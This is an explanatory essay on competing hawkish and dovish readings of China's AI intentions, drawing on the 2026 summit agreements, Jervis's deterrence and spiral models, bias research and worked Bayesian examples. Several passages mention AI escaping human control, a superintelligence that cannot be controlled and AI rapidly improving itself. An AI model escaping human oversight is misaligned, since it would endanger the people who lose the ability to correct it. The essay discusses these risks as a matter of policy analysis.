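# Hawkish and dovish readings of US-China AI competition

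## What do "hawkish" and "dovish" mean in the US-China AI debate?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and American analysts disagree about what the Chinese government wants from it. The hawkish reading is that China seeks AI dominance at other countries' expense, so the United States should stay ahead and deny China key inputs such as advanced chips. The dovish reading is that China's aims are mainly economic or defensive, or that racing is the greater danger, so restraint and agreements are worth trying. Each label covers several beliefs, and a person can hold some without the others.

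Both camps could find support in an event from September 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, reported both agreements. Unnamed analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the extended tariff truce. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) quoted George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, a few days before the summit, when the incident channel was still an American proposal. Chen called the decision to keep talking "significant" and said the channel set a precedent that other countries might follow.

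Others thought the summit achieved very little. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (2026), a set of short expert comments, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found "little progress on AI". He expected the incident channel to be of little use because China has trouble sharing information in a crisis. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called the whole summit "pageantry and procrastination".

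Neither Chen nor Bresnick disputed what the governments had agreed to. Chen counted a precedent as progress, while Bresnick considered what would happen in an actual incident. Both judgements rest on beliefs about China and AI that predate the summit.

### The basic terms

The White House called the agreed dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the two texts printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still used "AI".

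Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human across almost all fields. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less demanding standard, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chinese texts use a term for AGI that can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of work without necessarily matching people at them. An official who endorses it may therefore be promising much less than an American reader assumes. In this debate, a race to AGI means a state's deliberate effort to reach AGI before its rival. Heavy general investment in AI does not count as a race.

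Compute means the chips and computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Chip controls are the US export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Regulators focus on chips because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, whereas ideas and engineers cross borders easily.

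Finished models can cross borders easily too. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the company that released it cannot take it back. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. So Washington can restrict what Chinese companies buy, but it has far less control over who abroad adopts their models.

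### Four questions under two labels

People usually call someone a hawk or a dove based on that person's view of what China wants. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, is pessimistic about China's aims in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026). He notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and argues that Beijing is building tools and standards that will carry those values abroad. A dove could see the same requirement mainly as domestic censorship, written for Chinese users by a party worried about its hold on power, and the requirement alone is not enough to determine which reading is right.

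People who agree about China can still disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth. Some expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a December 2025 letter, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, described how AI might bring such an advantage. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's command-and-control systems through cyberattacks, or keep improving itself so quickly that no other laboratory could ever catch up. In either case, a lead of a few weeks could decide the competition.

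Wang doubts it, because Chinese laboratories are behind American ones "but not by years". He writes that they would probably reach superintelligence soon afterwards, and the United States would lose its monopoly as it once lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes the letter in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, argues that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made a great difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race then depends on which of those situations the United States and China are in, and on whether AI will be a weapon that outclasses even nuclear ones.

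Wang says his argument holds unless the advantage is "decisive immediately". I think this is the point on which hawks and doves disagree.

A follower six months behind is safe if the leader needs years to turn a breakthrough into power, but not if the leader needs only weeks. Drexel, writing in June 2026, sides with Wang and says that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt such a sudden takeoff. That remark is in tension with the announcements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI companies, who had both said by September that they were slowing down on safety grounds.

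The slowdowns are part of the argument over how dangerous racing is. A developer in a hurry has less time to test what it has built. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who sees a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is. People can fear one whatever they think of Beijing's motives, because two governments with good intentions could still rush each other into an accident.

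What the United States should do depends on all of these answers together. An analyst may believe that China wants dominance and that a lead would be decisive. If that analyst also thinks the technology is fairly safe, the obvious policy is to speed up and cut off China's chips. If the analyst instead thinks AI could escape human control, both speeding up and stopping alone look reckless, which leaves some kind of deal that each side can verify. An analyst who expects no lead to last may care more about getting AI into factories and offices, whatever China wants. Governments can also pursue several policies at once. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks did not include chip controls, so Washington could negotiate about incidents and keep restricting chips.

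### People who fit neither label

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, uses hawkish language about China and also runs the talks with it. In early September 2026, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in New York, he proposed the incident mechanism to China's vice premier, He Lifeng. In November, he defended the dialogue, which includes exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. It carries no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). These positions are consistent, since a government can want to win the race and also want a direct way to communicate with its rival.

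Some former American officials make a hawkish case for safety talks with Beijing. They argue that the talks would show Washington something about China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). On that view, talks are worth having even if Washington doesn't trust Beijing.

People who talk about winning in AI disagree about whether to sell chips to China. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI wins", yet in December 2025 he had said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued during 2025 that America wins by keeping the world's developers, including Chinese ones, on American technology. His company stands to profit from that policy, which is a reason to treat the argument with caution but does not refute it. Huang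 joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, when H200 sales were at an impasse, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By November the administration had moved toward tighter chip restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs among the things that could strain relations.

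Drexel distrusts Beijing, but he thinks neither country is likely to gain a lasting, dominant lead in AI and that Washington pays too much attention to the prospect. He still wants to stop American companies from helping to build China's AI industry in sensitive fields. He also wants more hard-headed diplomacy, modeled on nuclear arms control, which limited the number of weapons while letting the United States pursue better ones at lower cost. People who doubt that either country will gain a lasting lead can therefore still support restrictions. So can people who doubt that China is racing at all, since they may back chip controls to keep the Chinese military from getting more compute.

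Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to label. He announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Someone who fears both the risks of AI and a Chinese lead has a strong reason to want China to slow down too, and so to want an agreement with a government he distrusts.

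| Person | Belief about China or the race | Policy | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Whoever wins in AI wins overall | No slowdown and no global rules; a dialogue with Beijing; chip sales in 2025, new chip curbs in 2026 | September 2026, ABC News; November 2026, CNA |
| Scott Bessent | A Chinese win would outweigh everything else | Keep the lead and talk about testing and incidents | September 2026, Gonzalez; November 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* |
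| Bill Drexel | Beijing spreads authoritarian values, but a dominant lead is unlikely | Restrict American help to China's AI industry; negotiate controls that favour the US | June 2026, Drexel |
| Dario Amodei | Chinese companies could pull ahead, at a cost to US security | Precautionary slowdown | September 2026, ABC News |
| Dan Wang | China follows closely, so a decisive lead is doubtful | More electricity, manufacturing and everyday use of AI in the US | December 2025, Lowy Institute |

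Mixed positions like this predate the current models. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued against thinking of AI as a race and called for cooperation with China. But they also wrote of China's "aggressive pursuit of AI for military use" and thought it worth paying to stay ahead in military applications. Part of their case was a forecast that AI would improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. That forecast was based on the technology of 2019 and is not a reliable guide today.

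### Intent and capability

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence of what China can do as evidence of what its leaders want. Capability includes the number of chips in Chinese data centres and the quality of Chinese models, while intent is what the leadership means to do with them. When Chinese laboratories trail American ones by a few months, that is evidence of capability but not of intent, because a state bent on dominance and a group of companies trying to sell software would both want to be that close.

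The inference fails in the other direction too. If China has no crash programme to build AGI, its leaders may not want one, or they may want one and lack the chips. American controls are meant to keep China short of chips, so the longer they work, the less the absence of a crash programme shows about what China's leaders want. Bresnick's doubt about the incident channel has the same ambiguity. If an AI system causes damage across borders and nobody in Beijing answers the call, officials there may be hiding something, or their bureaucracy may be too slow and secretive to respond.

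Hawks have a reasonable case for planning around China's capability rather than its intentions. Leaders can change their minds, or be replaced, much faster than a country can build data centres, and nobody in Washington can directly observe a Chinese leader's intentions. But a government that looks only at capability will find any strong rival threatening, whatever the rival wants, and won't be able to tell when a bargain is available. Policy has to account for both capability and intentions, but claims about each need their own evidence.

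### Timeline

When a claim was made matters almost as much as who made it, because the technology and American policy have changed several times since the debate began.

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and chip-making machines.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for their governments' first dedicated talks on AI.
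- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that comes close to leading American ones.
- **December 2025:** Trump says Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, after which China announces an AI dialogue.
- **September 2026:** The two governments agree in Washington on the dialogue and an incident channel.
- **November 2026:** In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agree that humans must stay involved in major military AI decisions, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), while Trump vows to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*.

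## How can one act support opposite readings of a rival's intentions?

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known answer in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He wrote it during the Cold War, when Americans disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was arming for conquest or out of fear. The two camps had much the same evidence but different theories of how wars start.

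### Deterrence and spirals

In the deterrence model, a government prevents conflict by being firm with an aggressive rival from the start. The rival wants more than it admits, and it takes each concession as proof that threats work, so it makes new demands. When the government finally warns that it will concede no more, the rival doesn't believe it and keeps pushing until conflict breaks out.

In the spiral model, conflict arises when states that want security misread each other's defensive steps as hostile. Punishment frightens or angers the rival, which arms itself or becomes more willing to fight. The first government concludes that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Two countries with only minor differences can come close to war this way, so conciliation is the safer policy.

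MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's book, uses the later label "deterrence model" for ideas that he called simply "deterrence". Both models trace war to a government's mistake about how its rival will respond. Misdiagnosing the rival does harm because threats can make a frightened state hostile, and concessions can encourage an aggressor.

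Acting on a mistaken reading of a rival's intentions can have effects that hide the mistake. If threats lead a frightened rival to arm, its new weapons look like proof that it was hostile all along. If a concession emboldens an aggressor, the people who recommended the concession can say that it was too small or came too late.

The handout also explains when each policy is safer. Firmness works best against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is probing to find out whether others have noticed. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, since a strong state is more likely to think its threats produced them. They are also riskier when they help the rival take more later. China is strong, and compute has many later uses, so chip controls are a natural test of the two models. But firmness becomes more dangerous when the rival believes its claims are legitimate, as a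 government may when it claims a right to develop its own technology.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how states that only want to be safe can still threaten each other. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, British ministers called it an offensive weapon because Germany's army could invade Britain if the Royal Navy lost control of the sea. They were partly right about the fleet, but they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to British ships.

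Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes spirals in which a state knows that the measures it takes for its own safety threaten others, and takes them anyway. Because these spirals don't depend on misunderstanding, better communication would not stop them.

Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Together they give four possible situations.

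| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even a satisfied state behaves like an aggressor | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

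Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case. Leaders expected the next war to be short and the attacker to win. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but the belief had already contributed to arms races and created pressure to strike first. Governments' beliefs about AI could do similar damage, whether or not they are true.

Jervis noted that governments expecting quick, decisive wars cannot wait for clear proof of a rival's plans, so they more readily interpret ambiguous signs as hostile. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb followed this pattern. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. An analyst who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage within weeks has the same reason to act on weak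 evidence about China.

Nobody has settled whether AI favours offence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the disagreement. Some analysts fear that AI will help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs for nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence were behind them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner can exploit it.

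The second variable is easier to judge, because offensive and defensive AI mostly look alike. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies with both civilian and military uses partly by how easily an observer can tell those uses apart. Observers can easily tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. AI uses are even harder to tell apart, because the same model running on the same chips can check a bank's software for flaws or search an enemy's power grid for them.

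AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Jervis thought a country's level of arms spending could reveal something about its aims even when the weapons themselves did not. Spending on AI reveals less, because a country can build large data centres for purely commercial reasons.

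Jervis's analysis of nuclear missiles suggests that rivals might read each other's intentions more easily if weapons suited to retaliation differed from those suited to a first strike. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so owning them revealed little about a country's intentions. Submarine-launched missiles were suited to retaliation but of little use for hunting other submarines, so each side could build them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. AI has no obvious equivalent yet. Some researchers want to develop forms of AI that favour defenders, though Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed to learn whether this is possible.

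### Why governments excuse themselves and blame their rivals

In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He said that any country that complained the treaty was directed against it should be reminded of the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would be evidence of aggressive intent. Jervis used the exchange to show two linked failures of empathy. Leaders assume that others know their own weapons are defensive, so they conclude that anyone who arms in response must be planning an attack.

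Kahneman and Renshon's *Why Hawks Win* (2007) recounts how Acheson made the same assumption in Korea a year later. As American-led forces advanced north towards China, he was sure Beijing could see that they meant China no harm. China had warned that it would intervene, and it eventually sent almost 800,000 troops. Washington took the intervention as a sign of deep hostility, but some historians now think Chinese leaders may have feared for their regime.

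The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon explain such episodes partly by the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute other people's behaviour to their character and underrate their situation. People are much readier to blame circumstances for their own behaviour. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really believed. Even when participants knew that a writer had been assigned a side, they guessed that the essay reflected the writer's own views. Their guesses were almost the same as for writers who had chosen freely.

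People tend to give too much weight to circumstances, and too little to character, when they explain a distrusted rival's friendly acts. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon 2009) cites interviews with political activists in five Middle Eastern countries, who attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character and friendly acts to circumstances. A hawk who thinks this way could read a Chinese refusal to discuss AI incidents as proof of bad faith and an agreement to discuss them as a result of economic weakness, so neither answer would count against the hawkish reading.

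Other biases make compromise harder. People rate an offer lower when they think a rival made it. Israeli Jews, for example, rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. People also treat a benefit as certain when it depends on something that may never happen. During the talks with Egypt in the 1970s, Israeli hawks stressed how useful the Sinai Peninsula would be in another war. Kahneman and Renshon argue that this drew attention away from the chance that returning it would prevent the war. Some arguments for racing to superintelligence have the same structure. Having it first would be enormously valuable if it brought a decisive advantage, but people who focus on that value can overlook how likely the advantage is, or whether the race itself makes conflict more likely.

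Evidence is mixed on whether imagining the rival's point of view is a good remedy. In one experiment described in *Hawkish Biases*, people who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives in a computer game became more suspicious of them. Kai Quek, whose work appears on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found with Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer that in China and the United States, the effect of taking the other side's perspective depended on what people already believed. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that relying on this remedy carries risks.

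A sense of power may add to the problem in a rivalry between the world's two strongest countries. *The Damocles Delusion*, which draws on experiments in both countries, found that people perceive greater threats when they feel that their own state is powerful. Feeling powerful made them rely more on gut instinct and prior beliefs.

### When suspicion is right

Kahneman and Renshon claim that hawks are "more persuasive than they deserve to be", not that they are usually wrong. In 2007 they wrote that every bias on their list favoured hawks, but in a longer 2009 essay they softened this to "almost without exception" and conceded that optimism can also mislead people about the chances of a negotiated peace. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with international conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon accept that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. Some suspicion is also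 prudent, because a government may reasonably want much better than even odds before it trusts a dangerous adversary.

The 1930s are the standard case against the spiral model. British leaders had concluded from the First World War that needless hostility was a great danger, and treated Hitler as a man with limited, legitimate grievances. Jervis judged that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but that when applied to Hitler it "helped destroy Europe". Hawks can fairly say that being too sensitive to a rival's fears is also a bias.

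In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons could be for. He was right to infer that they were not for defence, though he did so late. Jervis cautioned that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others and so how much defence a rival might want.

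Offensive realists go further and argue that even good evidence about intentions would not help much. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, holds that no state can be certain what another intends, and that intentions can change. He concludes that great powers should seek as much power as they can get. Jervis accepted much of the premise, writing that "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power". Hawks who plan around China's capability rather than its intentions reason the same way.

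Mearsheimer's conclusion is harder to accept, because uncertainty comes in degrees. A 5% chance that China is racing and an 80% chance justify different policies. Assuming the worst can also frighten a rival into doing what everyone feared. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) describes how Cold War estimates of intent combined an analysis of enemy capabilities with worst-case scenarios, a method that makes any strong rival look alarming. But the realist argument is strong if a lead in AI would be decisive, because a government that had wrongly trusted its rival might be unable to correct the mistake.

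A state with defensive motives can still be dangerous. In 1799, France's rulers wanted mainly to protect the republic and the territory it had already gained, but they thought that only an offensive could do it, so their neighbours faced war regardless of the motive. China could likewise race to AGI out of fear of the United States. Strong evidence that China is racing may therefore be weak evidence about why.

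### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, two analysts disagree about whether China is in a race to AGI. One initially thinks the probability is 80%, and the other 20%.

China then publishes a broad plan to develop AI. Both analysts think there was a 0.8 chance of such a plan if China is racing and a 0.7 chance if it isn't, because most large countries want an AI industry. Under Bayes' rule, each analyst multiplies their starting odds of a race by the ratio of those likelihoods, about 1.14. The first analyst's odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 4.6 to 1, which raises the probability of a race from 80% to about 82%. The second analyst's probability rises from 20% to about 22%.

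Now suppose they discover a centralised national AGI project instead. Both put the chance of seeing one at 0.4 if China is racing, since a racing government might hide its project or leave the work to companies. They put it at 0.05 if China isn't racing. The ratio is now 8, so the first analyst moves to 97% and the second to 67%.

| What the analysts see | Likelihood if racing | Likelihood if not racing | Analyst starting at 80% | Analyst starting at 20% |
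|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad AI plan | 0.8 | 0.7 | 82% | 22% |
| A centralised national AGI project | 0.4 | 0.05 | 97% | 67% |
| No sign of such a project | 0.6 | 0.95 | 72% | 14% |

The plan leaves the analysts 60 percentage points apart, as before, while the project halves the gap. About sixteen broad plans would match the effect of one national project if each plan were independent evidence, but official plans that repeat one another are not independent. Finding no project lowers both analysts' estimates, but by less than finding one raises the second analyst's, because a racing state might have no visible project.

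The example assumes that the analysts agree on the likelihoods, but real analysts often don't. Suppose the first thinks that a China with modest aims would have only a 0.2 chance of publishing such a plan. That analyst's belief that China is racing rises to 94%. The second thinks that a racing state would be more discreet, and puts the chance of the plan at 0.7 if China is racing and 0.8 if it isn't, so the second analyst's belief falls to 18%. Their disagreement grows even though both read the same document and calculated correctly.

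Analysts should change their views substantially only in response to diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one reading than under the other. Writing down these likelihoods before the evidence arrives helps analysts avoid adjusting them to fit their beliefs. Jervis similarly advised in his 1976 book that people who disagree about an adversary should ask what behaviour would test their views, according to student notes on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki.

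Governments look for acts that a peaceful state would have little reason to take. Jervis gives the example of railways with no commercial value, which alarm a neighbour more than profitable ones do. For AI, Rendall and colleagues look for the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in October 2026 they did not yet see them at that level. Secrecy is an awkward test because it is hard to see when it succeeds, but broad technology controls would be difficult to hide.

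### Costly signals

A government can also deliberately produce diagnostic evidence of its intentions by sending a costly signal, an act that a state with different intentions would find too expensive or risky to imitate. In 1922, Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each gave up something that would have been useful in attacking the other. The two countries were at war by the end of 1941, so a signal that was informative when sent can become outdated.

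An expensive act is evidence of a state's intentions only if the expense would burden a state with one intention more than a state with the other. A large data centre costs billions of dollars whether its owner wants to dominate the world or sell software, so the expense alone does not show which it wants.

Sharing research on AI safety is useful, but it is weak evidence of a state's intentions. Rendall and colleagues recommend it partly as a sign of cooperative intent, and compare it to America's decision to share information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But they also point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Even a government determined to win the AI race would have its own reason to share. Admitting foreign inspectors to large data centres would reveal more, because a state that was secretly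 racing would risk exposure.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a mathematical model of crisis bargaining to show that even "cheap talk" can change what states believe about each other's intentions. In the model, a threatened state can give in or refuse, but it can also build weapons, find allies or strike first. Making a threat is therefore risky, which gives listeners a reason to take it seriously. A promise of peaceful intent is less informative because an aggressor would also be willing to make one.

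Even a well-chosen signal may have little effect on the people who receive it. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), an experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less in response to new signals, whether or not the signals were costly. Wayne said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. Governments usually make decisions about rivals in groups, so an American or Chinese concession on AI could be real evidence of restraint and still fail to persuade the other side.

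## Why do hawks think China seeks AI dominance?

American hawks base their case on the character of the Chinese government, its long-run strategy towards the United States, and the power that AGI might give to whoever builds it first. Only the argument about strategy is mainly about what Beijing wants now, so a hawk who relies on either of the others could still want the United States to hurry even after learning that China has no AGI programme.

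### A one-party state with powerful AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument from the regime in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar one in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Put together, their reasoning runs like this:

1. Dictators depend on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup.
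2. Powerful AI would end that dependence. A ruler could command obedient robots and have AI search everyone's communications for disloyalty.
3. The Chinese Communist Party already runs a surveillance state and has used it against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, so it would probably use these tools too.
4. A country well ahead in AI could also overpower other countries.
5. Therefore democracies must not let the party take the lead.

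The premises about repression are hard to dispute because they are based on things the party has already done. The inference from repression at home to coercion abroad is weaker, since a government can treat its own people harshly and still want little from other countries. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", and relies instead on the record of dictators in general and on the party's aims for Taiwan.

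Amodei thinks AI-enabled repression would be a disaster even if no country conquered another. If several powers each had their own advanced AI, none might be able to defeat the others, but each could repress its own population indefinitely. This is a serious moral concern, but it is hard to see how winning a race would solve it. An American lead of a few months would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from using AI for repression at home once it had the technology, and Amodei says such repression may be the default outcome within China. Preventing it would require either keeping powerful AI out of China altogether or bargaining over its use.

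Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, because China combines advanced AI, autocracy and high-tech surveillance. But he also includes democracies with advanced AI, which he ranks second, and AI companies, including his own, which he ranks fourth.

His remedy has changed little since October 2024, when he proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would then offer countries that joined a share of AI's benefits, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy was "against US national security interests". His main reason was that nobody knew how to control the superintelligence the coalition would be racing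 to build.

### The claim that Beijing wants to displace the United States

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, gave the fullest version of the strategic argument in his 2021 book *The Long Game*. He argues that China has tried since the end of the Cold War to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then worldwide. He draws on a large collection of Chinese Communist Party texts and checks them against what China did.

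Doshi divides the strategy into stages, each of which began when Chinese leaders changed their view of American power. After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, they saw the United States as strong and threatening, so they worked quietly to weaken its hold over China. After the 2008 financial crisis, they built up their own influence in Asia. Since about 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump, they have sought influence worldwide. China's military purchases fit this pattern. During the first stage, it invested in submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships away, and put off acquiring aircraft carriers, which would have alarmed its neighbours.

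AI matters in the latest stage because party leaders describe a new technological revolution as a chance to overtake the West. If Beijing wants to displace the United States, and AI will be a main source of national power, then Beijing presumably wants to lead in AI. But a country can try to lead in AI through factories, exports and military applications without racing to AGI. Doshi's book also came out before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover how Chinese leaders have reacted to recent models.

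David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan reject the larger claim in *What Does China Want?* (*International Security*, 2025). They examined about 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, looking at phrases that American analysts often quote as signs of global ambition, such as "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West declining". They concluded that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry mostly about stability at home, and that its aims are limited, long-standing and mainly about borders, sovereignty and foreign trade.

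Hawks have two good answers to the argument by Kang and his colleagues that China's aims are limited. First, most of the material behind that argument is public, and public claims of modest aims are weak evidence. Doshi uses internal party texts and military purchases partly to get around this problem. Second, Kang and his colleagues count Taiwan among China's limited aims. A government with no wish to run the world could still fight the United States over an island that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

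Even so, their study weakens the hawkish case in one important respect. A country with limited aims has less reason to gamble on an AI system it may not be able to control, so Doshi's critics need to show only that the ambitions of China's leaders have limits, not that China is harmless. The two works disagree about China's ambitions in general, and neither contains much evidence about AGI.

### What a lead might be worth

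Hawks can argue for American haste without knowing Beijing's intentions. If AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, even a modest chance that China is racing to build it could justify moving quickly. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

Aschenbrenner's model for a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei similarly likened a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen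 facing Marines from the Second World War.

Both comparisons depend on a gap of years, but Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months. If a century of progress took a decade, a three-month lead would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress, far smaller than the gap between the coalition and Iraq.

A lead of months would be decisive only if progress were much faster still. Aschenbrenner thinks it might be, if AI starts rapidly improving itself. That possibility looks less speculative than it did in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

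Invented numbers can illustrate the argument for haste. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China is racing and a 50% chance that winning would be decisive. Suppose also that a racing China would have a 60% chance of beating the United States if the United States didn't hurry, but only 20% if it did. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of a decisive Chinese victory without American haste and 1% with it.

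| Assumptions | Chance of a decisive Chinese victory if the US does not hurry | Chance if the US hurries |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3% | 1% |
| The chance that winning is decisive is 5%, not 50% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| American haste raises the chance that China races to 30% | 3% | 3% |

A gain of two percentage points matters a great deal if the loss would be permanent, so hawks can admit doubts about China's aims and still want the United States to hurry. But the gain is almost zero if a lead is unlikely to be decisive, and there is no gain at all if American haste leads China to race.

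Haste also makes accidents more likely. If losing control of AI would be as bad as losing to China, then hurrying is a mistake once it adds more than two percentage points to the risk of losing control. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety. Aschenbrenner also takes that risk seriously, but he sees it as a reason to get further ahead. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it could slow down for six months at a critical moment and still be ahead. A lead of only a few months would leave almost no time for this.

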